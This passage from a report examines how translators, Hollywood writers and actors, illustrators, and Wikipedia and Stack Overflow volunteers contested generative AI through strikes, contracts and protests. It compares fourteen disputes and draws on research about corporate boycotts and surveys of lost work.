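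HarperCollins France replied that it was running tests, that sales of its romance series had fallen for years and that it wanted to keep prices low. It denied that machines alone were translating any of the series. This was consistent with the translators' complaint, which was about machine translation that a person then corrects.

In post-editing, software translates the whole text first, and a person then corrects it against the original. Light post-editing aims for a text that readers can understand, while full post-editing aims for one as good as a human translation. Clients usually pay less per word than for a new translation, on the grounds that most of the work is already done.

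Translators object that post-editing hides a loss of quality, because correcting errors is different from writing well. Suppose a heroine in an English romance ignores the man she is angry with: "She didn't look at him. She looked at the door." A machine might produce "Elle ne le regarda pas. Elle regarda la porte." This contains no mistakes, so a post-editor has nothing to fix. A translator starting from the English might have written "Elle n'avait d'yeux que pour la porte" (she had eyes only for the door), which turns a phrase about love into a snub. The reader never learns that a better sentence was possible, and neither does a publisher that counts only the remaining errors.

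Pay makes this worse. In a hypothetical example, a translator who translates 2,000 words a day at 7 cents a word earns €140. If post-editing pays half as much per word, she needs to get through 4,000 words a day to earn the same. If careful work allows only 3,000, she either earns €105 or hurries, and the easiest way to hurry is to leave acceptable sentences alone. The same pressure exists whenever pay per word falls by a larger percentage than the time each word takes.

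The translators' objection has limits. Some readers of cheap romances may prefer more books at €5 to better prose, and a good post-editor with enough time can rewrite as much of the machine translation as she likes. To test the translators' claim, a publisher could ask readers for their opinions of chapters produced by both methods, without saying which is which, and ask bilingual reviewers to look for what the machine version had lost. Counting mistakes would not be enough, because a translation can lose something without containing an error.

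The European Council of Literary Translators' Associations (CEATL) objects to poor pay, but it also regards literary translation as human work and wants public money to support translations made by people. That position would exclude post-edited machine translations even if readers liked them, so evidence about quality can't settle the whole disagreement.

### Why translators have won less

Amazon gave way within days, while Harlequin defended its tests against similar complaints from translators about quality and jobs. One difference is that strangers can recognize a performer's voice, while readers may not know the name of the person who translated their last ten romances. Fontana describes an August 2025 case in which a Berlin court ruled for Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, after a YouTuber used an AI voice confusingly similar to his. A translator may own the copyright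 in her published translation, but a publisher could use machine translation for the next novel in a series without copying any of her text.

The German boycott shows that a familiar voice does not by itself protect an actor from being replaced, since Netflix replaced both Rotermund and Flechtner. They objected to what might happen to their recordings later, which viewers could not hear, whereas the problem at Amazon was audible to anyone watching.

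Most literary translators are freelancers, which makes organizing harder still. A publisher can stop offering them work without dismissing anybody, and competition law can restrict how far they bargain together. The dubbing actors had one large customer with one standard contract, and by refusing to sign they could delay a series with a release date. Translators sell to many publishers and agencies on different terms. If those who work for Harlequin refuse to post-edit, the agency can look for other freelancers, and another publisher can start its own tests without having heard from those who refused.

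CEATL's demand about public money partly avoids this problem. Translation grants come from a few public bodies, and a funder that paid only for human translation would affect many publishers at once. Such a policy would have little effect on Harlequin, whose romances depend on sales, so the translators with the most immediate reason to protest would benefit least.

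## What strikes and union contracts changed

Hollywood's writers and actors have an advantage over Harlequin's translators because their employers bargain as a group. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) negotiates for the main studios, streaming services and broadcast networks, so one strike can halt most scripted production and one contract covers all those companies. The unions also publish the terms, so anyone can compare what they asked for with what they got.

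### What writers won in 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days in 2023. Afterwards the WGA (2023) published a table of its demands, the studios' last offer before the strike and the final terms. The Guild had demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that companies not use AI text as source material, and that nobody train AI on scripts covered by the contract. The studios rejected all three demands and offered an annual meeting about new technology.

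The settlement in September included these terms:

- AI is not a writer, and the text it produces does not count as literary, source or assigned material.
- Companies cannot make a writer use AI software such as ChatGPT. A writer may choose to use it if the company agrees.
- Companies must tell a writer when material they hand over contains AI-generated text.

The rule on source material protects writers' credit and pay. A television writer who adapts somebody else's story gets a "Teleplay by" credit instead of "Written by". Until 2026, that credit brought only about two-thirds of the residual, the payment for continued use of an episode. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* lists the first-year residuals for a one-hour episode on Netflix or another of the biggest streaming services as $23,216 for "Teleplay by" and $33,514 for "Written by". Without the rule, a studio could have asked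 a chatbot for a story, hired a writer to "adapt" it and paid her about $10,300 less. The 2026 contract gives "Teleplay by" writers the full residual if nobody else has a story credit, so in television the AI rule now protects a writer's credit more than her residuals.

The Guild did not get its ban on AI writing. A studio can still generate a draft, tell the writer that AI produced it and ask her to fix it.

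The Guild did not get the ban on training it wanted. It only reserved the right to argue that training on members' scripts breaches the contract or the law, which left the question to a future arbitrator or court. The studios had offered terms worth $86 million a year and the Guild had demanded $429 million. They settled at $233 million, a little under halfway between the two. On AI, the studios had first offered a meeting but eventually agreed to enforceable rules for everything except training.

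### What writers added in 2026

The WGA's next contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. It keeps the 2023 terms and adds a duty to tell the Guild about some training licences. According to the contract text in WGA (2026), a company must give written notice if it licenses scripts for AI training and the licence meets all of these conditions:

- The licensee is an outside company.
- The studio receives compensation.
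- The AI system is commercially available to the public.
- The purpose is to create new outputs.

The Guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any", and may have to keep what it learns confidential. It cannot veto the licence or insist on payment. Because the duty arises when a company "grants" a licence, the Guild may hear about a deal only after the parties have signed it.

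The conditions don't cover many cases. Amazon, for example, pays residuals under this contract as a streaming service and also builds AI models. It could train those models on scripts for its own series without notifying the Guild, because its AI division is not an outside company. A studio could also hire an AI company to build a private writing tool from its archive without notice, because the public could not buy that tool.

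The notice still has some value, because the Guild cannot easily use the legal argument it reserved in 2023 against a licence it doesn't know about. Each company must also meet the Guild at least twice a year, if asked, to discuss its use of AI. The studios had once offered an annual meeting instead of rules, and the Guild now has meetings as well as rules.

Hollywood contracts usually last three years. WGA East explains that the negotiators accepted four in return for money for the writers' health fund, which will receive at least $321 million in additional contributions. Writers may well have needed that more than stricter AI terms, but they gave up a chance to renegotiate the AI terms in 2029. By September 2026 the Guild was urging studios to "come off the sidelines" over AI, in a headline in its magazine (Henerson, 2026).

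### Actors and their digital replicas

SAG-AFTRA members were on strike from 14 July to 9 November 2023. According to SAG-AFTRA's (2023) explanation to members, the contract that followed requires a studio to give an actor at least 48 hours' notice and get their consent before making a digital replica of them. The studio must get consent again before using the replica, and in most cases must pay for the use. It may not use replicas to avoid hiring background actors, which is one of the few terms in these contracts that deals directly with replacement.

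The two sides agreed the 2026 contract without a strike. Talks took about six weeks, running from 9 February to 15 March and from 27 April to 2 May (AMPTP, 2026). The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the studios had arrived "with a different perspective" (AFP, *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI*, 2026). The new terms mostly close gaps in the old ones, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

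| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Protection unclear | Same protection as a scanned replica |
| Altering a performance with a replica | No new consent if the change stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded" | "Scripted" covers only a script the actor had received by the last day of filming the scene |
| Replica the studio did not make itself | Consent, but pay open to negotiation | At least the day rate, plus residuals where an actor would earn them |
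| Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 |
| Using replicas during a strike | No specific ban | Banned where the studio needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Licensing performances for AI training | No duty to notify | Notice to the union and a meeting on request |

Suppose an actor films a scene in which her character refuses a bribe, and the studio later rewrites the story so that the character takes it. Under the 2023 wording, the studio could have altered her lines with a replica and cited the new script as justification. Because of the change to "scripted", the studio now needs her consent.

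The dubbing rule gives American actors a say over AI versions of their voices in other languages, but it does not protect the German actors who would otherwise dub their parts. If Hollywood stars consent, those German actors could lose work because of a contract they are not party to.

Members approved the 2023 contract with 78.33% in favour on a turnout of 38.15%. In 2026 the figures were 91.4% and 19.3%, Screen Daily reported. About 30% of eligible members voted yes in 2023, against about 18% in 2026. Because about four in five members did not vote in 2026, the larger majority is weak evidence of what most actors think of the AI terms, though it may reflect satisfaction among those who voted.

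### The video game strike

SAG-AFTRA's strike against video game companies ran from July 2024 to June 2025, longer than the two Hollywood strikes of 2023 combined. Members ratified the resulting contract with 95.04% in favour. It requires consent and disclosure when a company uses a digital replica, and it lets performers suspend their consent during a strike.

That last power matters because a company could otherwise keep using a performer's replica during a strike. For example, if an online game releases a new chapter every month and the company can generate dialogue from its lead actor's replica, players may not notice the strike, and the company has little reason to settle. The game contract leaves it to the performer to suspend consent, while the 2026 film contract forbids the studio to use the replica during a strike. The film version should protect nervous actors better, since they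 don't have to write to the studio.

### The test for synthetic performers

Under the 2023 contract, a studio that wanted to use a synthetic performer had to notify SAG-AFTRA and give it an opportunity to bargain. Nobody's consent was needed, because a synthetic performer isn't a copy of a real person. In 2026 the union wanted to add a fee that would make synthetic performers as expensive as real ones. People called it the "Tilly tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters*).

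The studios rejected a fee for using synthetic performers. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the fee was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*). The parties agreed instead that studios do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production.

In a hypothetical case, a streaming service making a series about a ferry disaster wants an AI-generated captain in four episodes. Generating him would cost $6,000, and hiring an actor would cost $40,000.

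1. The service checks whether the captain is a "Synthetic". He is if he seems human, is not recognizable as a particular actor and has no human voice behind him, and if the service has hired no actor for the role. If it pays someone to record his lines, he falls outside the definition and the remaining steps do not apply.
2. If he is a Synthetic, the service notifies SAG-AFTRA and bargains. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and any arbitration to take about a month, which matters little if the service asks early and a great deal if filming starts next week.
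3. The service argues that the captain adds significant value. It says he must stay under water for four minutes, which would endanger an actor. The union replies that the service could hire an actor and use his digital replica for the dangerous shots. That is a strong reply, because the synthetic captain has to offer more than a replica as well as more than a live actor.
4. If they do not agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages, which may exceed what the actor would have earned.

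The service would have a better case if the last episode revealed that the captain had been a computer simulation, since Crabtree-Ireland himself mentioned a character who "is itself synthetic" as a possible justification. The $34,000 saving would probably be its weakest argument, because the contract refers to value to the motion picture. But the parties left "significant additional value" undefined, and a producer could argue that the money would pay for a better shipwreck scene.

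Much of the rule's deterrent effect comes from the possibility of higher damages. Suppose the service uses the captain without a good justification. If the most it could lose in arbitration were the actor's $40,000, breaking the rule would be cheaper on average unless the union's chance of winning were above 85%. If the arbitrator could award three times that sum, the threshold would fall to 28%. Under the Tilly tax, the captain would always have cost at least as much as an actor, so the service would not have had to guess what an arbitrator would decide.

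Crabtree-Ireland argued that the uncertainty "is itself a deterrent". This is plausible for a minor role, where the saving is small and the first company to go to arbitration pays lawyers to settle the meaning of the phrase for everyone else. The argument is less convincing for a studio that wants to build a series of films around a synthetic star it would own outright, because the studio could afford the lawyers and make a fuller case about the value such a star brings.

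*SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reported that critics within the union warned that studios would face little constraint, and that the union cannot call a strike over synthetic performers until 2030. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that bargaining over real productions would help make the rules more concrete in the next contract. Both views could be right, but actors who lose parts before 2030 will get only what the union wins for them case by case.

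Advertisers had already accepted stronger terms than the studios did. According to SAG-AFTRA's announcement, its 2025 commercials contract includes terms to remove the economic advantage of using synthetic performers and bars the use of performers' data to train AI without their consent. The film contract gives actors only notice and a discussion about training, so the studios could have agreed to more.

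### Consent or lose the part

Critics say that for performers with little leverage, consent is in effect a condition of employment. A famous actor can refuse a replica and still get the role because the film needs her, but a background actor who refuses can expect the casting director to call the next person on the list. The German voice actors who rejected Netflix's training clause found that even established performers could face the same condition.

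SAG-AFTRA made a similar complaint during its own strike. In October 2023 the studios offered to require advance written consent and a description of the intended use. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) reported that the union rejected the offer, and that Crabtree-Ireland argued it would make actors sign away their likeness for a whole franchise.

The union has responded mainly by negotiating terms that limit what an actor's signature can cover and reduce what a studio gains by demanding one. Suppose a studio wants to use a supporting actor's replica for two scenes that would otherwise take her two days. If it has to pay her for those two days anyway, it saves on sets and crew but not on her wages. The 2026 minimum for replicas that a studio did not make itself matters for the same reason. Until then, a studio needed consent to use such a replica but could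 negotiate any price, so an actor with little bargaining power could end up with a low one.

The 2026 contract also requires studios to have an "articulable business reason" for asking an actor to agree to a scan. That should discourage them from scanning everyone in case the scans prove useful, though they do not have to volunteer the reason.

These terms protect a performer's income better than her freedom to refuse a replica. Neither union summary lists a rule against giving the part to someone more willing, and such a rule would be hard to enforce because a casting director can always cite another reason. The contract therefore does little for an actor who objects to replicas on principle rather than over pay, unless she is hard to replace.

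### Replica Studios: a contract with an AI company

In January 2024 SAG-AFTRA signed an agreement directly with an AI company, which remains rare. The company, Replica Studios, sold AI voices for video games and other media. The agreement required Replica to obtain performers' consent, negotiate over the use of their digital voices, and let them opt out of continued use in new works.

The union promised "industry-leading protections tailored to AI technology" and said that affected voiceover members had approved the deal. Many performers then wrote on social media that nobody had consulted them, according to Lewis Silkin's *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2024). Both statements could be true if a small group approved the agreement on behalf of a much larger one. The objectors had reason to care because a union agreement can make AI voices acceptable to buyers who had avoided them, and performers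 who never license their voices may lose work to those who do.

Replica had a reason to sign because it wanted professionals to record voices it could sell under a clear licence. The largest labs may lack that reason, since a lab that has already trained a model on speech from the internet may think it doesn't need the professionals. The agreement also did not bind Replica's customers. A game company that disliked the terms could buy from another supplier or clone a voice itself. Six months later, the union was on strike against game companies to win consent terms from them directly.

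### Why the labs can release what they like

The film contracts bind only the companies that sign them. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) is between the union and the AMPTP on behalf of a list of producers, and the WGA's contract has a similar list. A company does not join either list by making an AI model. SAG-AFTRA's consent rules had been in force for almost two years when Sora 2 generated a video of Bryan Cranston without his agreement. OpenAI broke no union contract by allowing this, and the union had to settle for a joint statement.

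One of the 2026 terms could bind an AI company directly. If a studio transfers ownership of a digital replica, the studio remains responsible for the actor's protections unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner promises in writing to honour those protections, including arbitration. A lab that bought replicas might have to make that promise. But the promise would cover only those replicas, and would not stop the lab from releasing a model that can imitate the same actors.

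Studios could also influence labs as customers. A studio that has to prove consent, restrict access to replicas and keep them secure will prefer video tools that make this easy, so companies that sell to Hollywood have a reason to build in such features. There is less reason to expect them to change what they offer everyone else. SAG-AFTRA valued its film and television contracts at $3.47 billion a year in 2023, so even if studios replaced every actor, they would save roughly that much on performers. This is a large market for a firm that makes only video tools, but it evidently wasn't enough to keep OpenAI in the business, since OpenAI closed Sora to concentrate on other products.

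If studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical in 2026, the test for them cannot yet have reduced any lab's orders by much. It may later, but by then the labs will have other buyers, including advertisers outside the union contract, small producers and people making videos at home.

Studios also supply labs with training data, and this connection may prove more useful to the unions. Film archives and scripts are valuable partly because their owners have clear rights to license them, and the unions will learn from the new notices who is buying. Disney's abandoned agreement with OpenAI included share warrants. If a similar deal covered training, the parties might have to argue over whether such warrants count as compensation. A lab that collects scripts from the internet without a licence does not trigger a notice.

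## Did the backlash cause the changes?

The effect of backlash is easier to establish when it ends in a union contract. After the 2023 writers' strike, the Hollywood studios signed AI terms that they had refused before it, so hardly anyone doubts that the strike mattered. A lab that switches off a feature three days after launch signs no agreement and need not give a reason. If a protest caused the change, the company would otherwise have kept the feature, or kept it much longer, but no one can observe what would have happened without the protest.

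Protests also usually coincide with other pressures. While SAG-AFTRA was objecting to Muse Image, India's government was planning to examine whether the tool broke its deepfake rules, according to Straight Arrow News' *Meta suddenly retracts new 'gross' AI feature*. India had tightened those rules in February, and people who generate illegal content now have three hours after a notification to take it down, down from 36. Clara Fulks, a digital literacy consultant, told the outlet that Meta has a large presence in India. The "feedback" that Meta credited may therefore have included pressure from the Indian government.

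A company may have planned its retreat before the backlash. Ed Lee, a law professor, accused OpenAI of orchestrating launches like Sora 2's for maximum publicity. OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, told Bloomberg Law that it was "absolutely not a press stunt". If Lee is right, OpenAI might have dropped the opt-out rule for characters even if the agencies had not objected.

Another problem is that failed protests give reporters less to write about, so news coverage can make protest look more successful than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 groups protest against AI products in a year and 40 of them win something. If reporters cover 80% of the wins and 20% of the failures, they write 32 stories about each. A reader who counts the stories will think that half of the protests succeed, when only a fifth do. If 20 of the 40 companies that changed course would have done so anyway,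 protest made the difference in only 10% of the 200 cases.

### Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

The effect of protest is easier to see when nobody is threatening to sue. On 2 June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, announced that it would test AI-written summaries at the top of some articles. It suspended the plan one day later, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*. The two-week test would have included about 10% of visitors to the mobile site, who would have had to opt in to see a summary.

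Wikipedia's volunteer editors objected to the idea in comments ranging from "Yuck" to "strongest possible oppose". One feared that the AI would act as a single editor with known reliability problems, whose writing would appear above text that thousands of people had checked. Another looked up the earlier "discussion" that the Foundation had cited and found that its only participant was a Foundation employee.

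News outlets at first reported that the Foundation had paused a running trial. Engadget's *Wikipedia cancels plan to test AI summaries after editors skewer the idea* later corrected this, because the test had never started. Since no reader had used the summaries, the Foundation had no usage figures that could have discouraged it. There was also no known legal threat, so the editors' reaction is by far the most likely cause.

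The Foundation conceded less than the editors' hostility might suggest. Neowin's *Wikipedia suffers backlash from human editors over AI summaries, prompting feature pause* reported that Marshall Miller, a senior director at the Foundation, promised not to bring summaries to Wikipedia "without editor involvement", but the Foundation remained interested in them. Wikipedia's rules have since moved closer to the editors' position. InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) reports that they have barred text from large language models in articles since March 2026, with exceptions for polishing one's own writing and for help with translation.

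The dispute at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, lasted longer. Its volunteer moderators had been deleting answers that people pasted in from ChatGPT, under a ban the site introduced in December 2022. At the end of May 2023 the company told them to stop in nearly all cases, saying that moderators were wrongly accusing too many people, especially newcomers. On 5 June many moderators stopped work, leaving reported posts unhandled and switching off the volunteer-run tools that catch spam.

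The strike lasted about two months. In the settlement, the company let moderators act against AI-written answers again, based on agreed kinds of evidence. It continued to pursue AI, and announced its own set of AI features, OverflowAI, during the strike. The moderators were unpaid, so the usual suspicion that a profession is protecting its income hardly applies, though they may have cared about their authority over the site.

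Wikipedia and Stack Overflow are unusually dependent on the people who objected. Wikipedia's editors write the encyclopedia, and Stack Overflow fills with junk when its moderators stop removing it. OpenAI does not need illustrators to keep ChatGPT running from day to day. These cases therefore show that protest alone can work, but not that it works on an AI lab.

### Fourteen disputes compared

The table compares these two cases with the earlier ones. The entries for the cost of conceding are judgements. "Low" means the company could keep the rest of its product, and "high" means it would have lost training data, labour savings or a large launch.

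| Case | Complaint | Main objectors | Legal threat | Cost of conceding | What changed | Time taken | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeviantArt, 2022 | Training allowed by default | Member artists | None reported | Low | Default reversed | 1–2 days | No return reported |
| ArtStation, 2022 | AI art on the home page; training | Member artists | None reported | Low | Optional "NoAI" tag | 3 days | Yes; on by default from 2026 |
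| Stability AI, 2022 | Training without consent | Illustrators | Some: EU opt-out right | Low | Opt-out for the next model | 1 day, after months of talks | Outsiders cannot check |
| Stack Overflow, 2023 | AI-written answers | Volunteer moderators | None reported | Medium | Moderators may remove them again | About 2 months | No return reported |
| Hollywood studios, 2023 | Replacement, credit, training | Writers' union | None reported; a strike | High | Rules on credit and disclosure | 148 days | Renewed in 2026 |
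| Instagram, 2024 | Training on pictures | Artists who left for Cara | Some: privacy regulators | High | A pause in Europe only | Weeks | No |
| Wikimedia, 2025 | Unreliable summaries | Volunteer editors | None reported | Low | Test cancelled | 1 day | Foundation still interested |
| Sora 2 characters, 2025 | Copying without permission | Studios, agencies | Strong | Medium | Promise of controls close to opt-in | 3 days | App closed in 2026 |
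| Sora 2 faces, 2025 | Copied performers | Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA, agencies | Some: state laws | Low | Stronger filters | 20 days | Photo rule loosened; app closed |
| Amazon anime dubs, 2025 | Poor acting, replacement | Fans, voice actors | None reported | Low | English AI dubs removed | Days | Unknown |
| Harlequin France, 2025 | Replacement | Translators | None reported | High | Nothing reported | – | – |
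| Netflix dubbing clause, 2026 | Training on voices | German voice actors | Growing | High | Training clause unchanged | – | – |
| Seedance 2.0, 2026 | Copied faces and characters | Studios, SAG-AFTRA | Strong | High | Safeguards; worldwide launch postponed | 4 days; a month | Added to CapCut later |
| Muse Image, 2026 | Likeness without consent | SAG-AFTRA, CAA, users | Some: Indian review | Low | Tagging of accounts withdrawn | 3 days | Remixing still on by default |

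In June 2024, Meta paused its plans to train AI on Europeans' Instagram posts because Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to. It went ahead the following year, and it made no concession to artists outside Europe.

Labs seem to concede quickly on likenesses and default settings and rarely on training data or replacement. Muse Image fits this pattern well, as do DeviantArt's default and the unsuccessful backlashes against Harlequin and Instagram. Several other cases do not. Amazon retreated within days from a product that replaced actors. Stability AI made an offer about training data a day after the ArtStation protest began. ArtStation took almost four years to change a default and did so only after a sale, so the new owner's wish to please 3D artists may explain the change better than the pictures posted in 2022. Netflix has resisted a complaint about people's voices for most of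 a year. The advertisers who signed SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract accepted a ban on training without consent.

The outcomes of these disputes correspond more closely to how much the company stood to lose by conceding than to the subject of the complaint. All seven disputes in which the company stood to lose little brought some change, in 20 days at most. Amazon lost a handful of bad soundtracks, and Stability AI's offer covered only a future model. Of the five disputes in which the company stood to lose a lot, three brought the objectors nothing or only a regulator's temporary pause. In the other two, the objectors could threaten the companies with large losses. The writers stopped work, and the film studios sent ByteDance legal letters. This interpretation is tentative because it is easy to judge a concession minor once a company has made it, and fourteen cases can support little more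 than a hypothesis.

No case in the table separates the effect of protest on an AI lab from the effect of legal pressure. Stability AI, OpenAI, ByteDance and Meta all faced some legal pressure as well as protest in the six disputes where they acted as AI labs. Nobody reported a legal threat in seven other disputes, and in four of those the company changed course within days, but those four involved two art sites, an encyclopedia and Amazon acting as a streaming service. OpenAI's history suggests that the law mattered. It pulled a ChatGPT voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson in 2024 after she objected, and it changed its rule on characters, but it let people go on making pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli. Bloomberg Law noted that a style, unlike a character or an actress's likeness, is not protectable property.

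### What studies of boycotts found

Researchers have larger samples for consumer boycotts. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) covers boycotts of American companies that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of 144 firms, 53 (37%) conceded, according to a Kellogg School summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Firms were more likely to concede when the press covered the boycott heavily, and coverage had more effect on firms whose reputation had recently declined. An earlier fall in sales made no significant difference.

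King compared boycotted firms with one another, so his results help predict which of them will concede but don't show how many would have changed the same policy without a boycott. Strong complaints may also attract heavy coverage, in which case the concessions are partly due to the complaints themselves.

Later counts gave lower rates. King (2011) examined 133 boycotts of 177 firms from the same years, and Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) gives a success rate of about 25%. The average target's shares fell half a percent after the announcement and 0.7% for each day of national coverage. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) reported that Mary-Hunter McDonnell, King and Sarah Soule followed 300 large companies from 1993 to 2009 and found that about 22% of 210 boycotts won a concession. In the table above, objectors gained something in eleven of the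 fourteen disputes (79%), if Meta's pause is credited to the regulator. The more likely explanation for this higher rate is that people remember and write about disputes that ended in a retreat, though AI companies may be easier to pressure than most.

Activists may also win slowly. The companies they targeted most often were the most likely to set up a social responsibility committee or publish a social responsibility report, and those steps tended to lead to further reform. Nike denied responsibility for its factories for years before campus protests in the late 1990s pushed it to adopt a code of conduct and audits. A study that covered only the first month would have recorded those early protests as failures, and the same could turn out to be true of the German voice actors.

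Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, argued that protest hurts companies. Her evidence includes a 4.7% fall in sales after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and her work with King on share prices around 342 protests that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. Soule and King used each company's past performance and the movement of the whole market to predict its returns from 20 days before the protest to five days after. The actual returns were 1.03% below the prediction on average.

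They then excluded every protest that coincided with other important company news, such as a lawsuit, merger or earnings report. For the remaining 274, the average shortfall was 0.40%, which was still statistically significant but less than half the original figure. The AI disputes have many such overlaps, and nobody has a comparable way to remove them.

Returns were about four percentage points lower for protests about labour issues than for other protests, and about 5.5 points lower for protests about consumer issues. Each extra paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with returns a further 0.1 points lower. Crowd size and the presence of a boycott made no detectable difference.

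*Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) had the best comparison group, though it measured publicity rather than concessions. It matched 221 boycotted firms with 221 others of similar size, reputation and past behaviour, and counted press releases about good works, such as disaster relief or support for schools. Boycotted firms issued an average of 2.42 of these releases in the six months before the boycott and 3.37 in the six months after, while the average for the matched firms fell from 2.61 to about 2.4. None of the releases after a boycott mentioned the boycott, and the firms did not give away more money than before. Each additional newspaper article about the boycott raised the rate of good-works releases by 12%.

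Some announcements AI companies make after a protest, such as a new fund for artists or a partnership with a film school, may look like a response without changing anything the artists complained about. That is a reason to leave announcements out of the "What changed" column unless they alter a product, a policy or a contract.

The newest research suggests that shoppers put little pressure on firms. The accounting researcher Danye Wang and two colleagues studied card payments and store visits for more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. After bad news about a firm's social or environmental conduct, its stores often lost less than one visit a day, and visits nearly always returned to normal within six weeks, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026). New customers often replaced those who left. Supporters may even buy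 more on purpose, which Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* calls a "buycott". Wang's results are compatible with Soule's, because a famous campaign can cut sales even if the average bad headline has little effect.

### From shoppers to professions

King's finding about press coverage is the part of the boycott research that applies best to AI disputes. King has said that typical boycotts do little to sales and that media attention matters more than petition signatures (Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*). Illustrators and translators make up a tiny share of any lab's customers, so they could hardly hurt its sales, but they can embarrass it. King also found that established organizations win more coverage than loose groups, and that a celebrity adds news value. Bryan Cranston had SAG-AFTRA behind him and a clip that any television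 station could show, whereas Harlequin's translators had no celebrity and no footage.

The share-price findings apply less well to the AI disputes. OpenAI and ByteDance had no listed shares during the disputes over Sora 2 and Seedance, and a single image feature is a tiny part of Meta's business. The protest data also exclude strikes and other union-sponsored events, so the labour protests they cover were held by sympathizers, such as students who walked out of class to support meatpackers. This leaves out organized workers like those who objected to Muse Image. The boycott samples have a similar gap because they consist mostly of campaigners and consumers who objected to a company's conduct but had little of their own income at stake.

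Wang suggested that investors, suppliers and regulators may have more power over a company than its shoppers do. AI labs' suppliers include the film studios and record companies whose licences the unions are already trying to influence. Nobody has yet tested Wang's suggestion on AI companies.

### Records that would settle it

The most useful documents would be those companies write before they launch. If an OpenAI launch plan from September 2025 already scheduled the move away from opt-out, the agencies' anger did not cause it. If the plan assumed that opt-out would stay, and a message on 3 October cited the agencies' complaints, those complaints probably did cause the move. For Muse Image, Meta managers' messages between 7 and 10 July would show whether they were discussing SAG-AFTRA, the Indian government or the number of people who had opted out.

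Courts can force companies to hand over internal documents, and OpenAI and Meta are both defending copyright cases. But those cases are mostly about training, so the plaintiffs have little reason to ask why a company withdrew a feature. Legal advice is also usually protected from disclosure in court. Chang told Bloomberg Law that OpenAI's lawyers work inside its product and research divisions, so the company could try to withhold parts of a launch review as legal advice. A disclosure like the one Netflix sent Matti Klemm covers only personal data and would not include discussions of strategy.

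Outsiders could learn a good deal by starting from launches instead of protests. They could list every image, video and voice feature that the large companies released over two years, then record which ones drew organized objections, which drew legal letters and which the companies changed within 90 days. The features that companies withdrew without any complaints would provide a baseline for how often they withdraw features anyway. Companies often drop features without announcing it, so the researchers would have to save product pages and terms of service throughout the study.

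## Surveys and labour-market studies of lost work

Professional associations have surveyed their members to find out whether illustrators and translators have lost the work they expected to lose, and economists have looked for losses in payrolls, job advertisements and the records of freelance websites. Company concessions don't show whether work was lost, because a company may withdraw a harmless product after a protest or keep a harmful one. The surveys and labour-market studies mostly agree on the direction of the change but differ considerably on its size.

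### What illustrators report

Britain's Association of Illustrators published its latest survey in autumn 2026. Of the 549 illustrators who replied, 46% said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI instead, up from 32% in 2025. The other figures come from 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the trade magazine The Bookseller. More than half of the respondents had earned less from illustration over the previous 12 months, and 22% had lost more than half of that income. Clients had sent AI images to 62% as part of a brief and had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw one. Some 31% reported pressure to accept lower fees, and 27% shorter deadlines.

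Among people who could put a figure on the work they had lost to AI, more than half estimated the loss at £2,500 or more over 12 months, four in ten at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. Their average loss was therefore at least about £3,400, even if each person lost only the minimum for their bracket and everyone below £2,500 lost nothing.

Illustrators often cannot know why they lost work. A client who stops calling may have switched to AI, hired somebody cheaper or cut the budget. Respondents could therefore have blamed AI for losses it did not cause and missed losses it did cause. AOI itself warned in its report against blaming AI alone, since a weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets had also hurt illustrators.

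Comics artists lost jobs to AI but also gained a little work from clients who hired them to redraw or refine AI-generated pictures, according to *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026).

### Who answers a campaign's survey

The Association of Illustrators (AOI) used its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, to ask readers to pass the survey on to "illustrators, agents, educators, graduates and creative networks". AOI said it would use the results in campaigning and in talks with the government. The invitation mentioned reduced fees and shorter deadlines before respondents had answered any questions, but it also invited replies from illustrators whom AI had not affected.

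People who have lost work have more reason to spend ten minutes on such a survey than people who have not. Statisticians call this self-selection, and the rule for weighing a protest also works here:

odds among those who reply = odds among all illustrators × how many times likelier the affected are to reply

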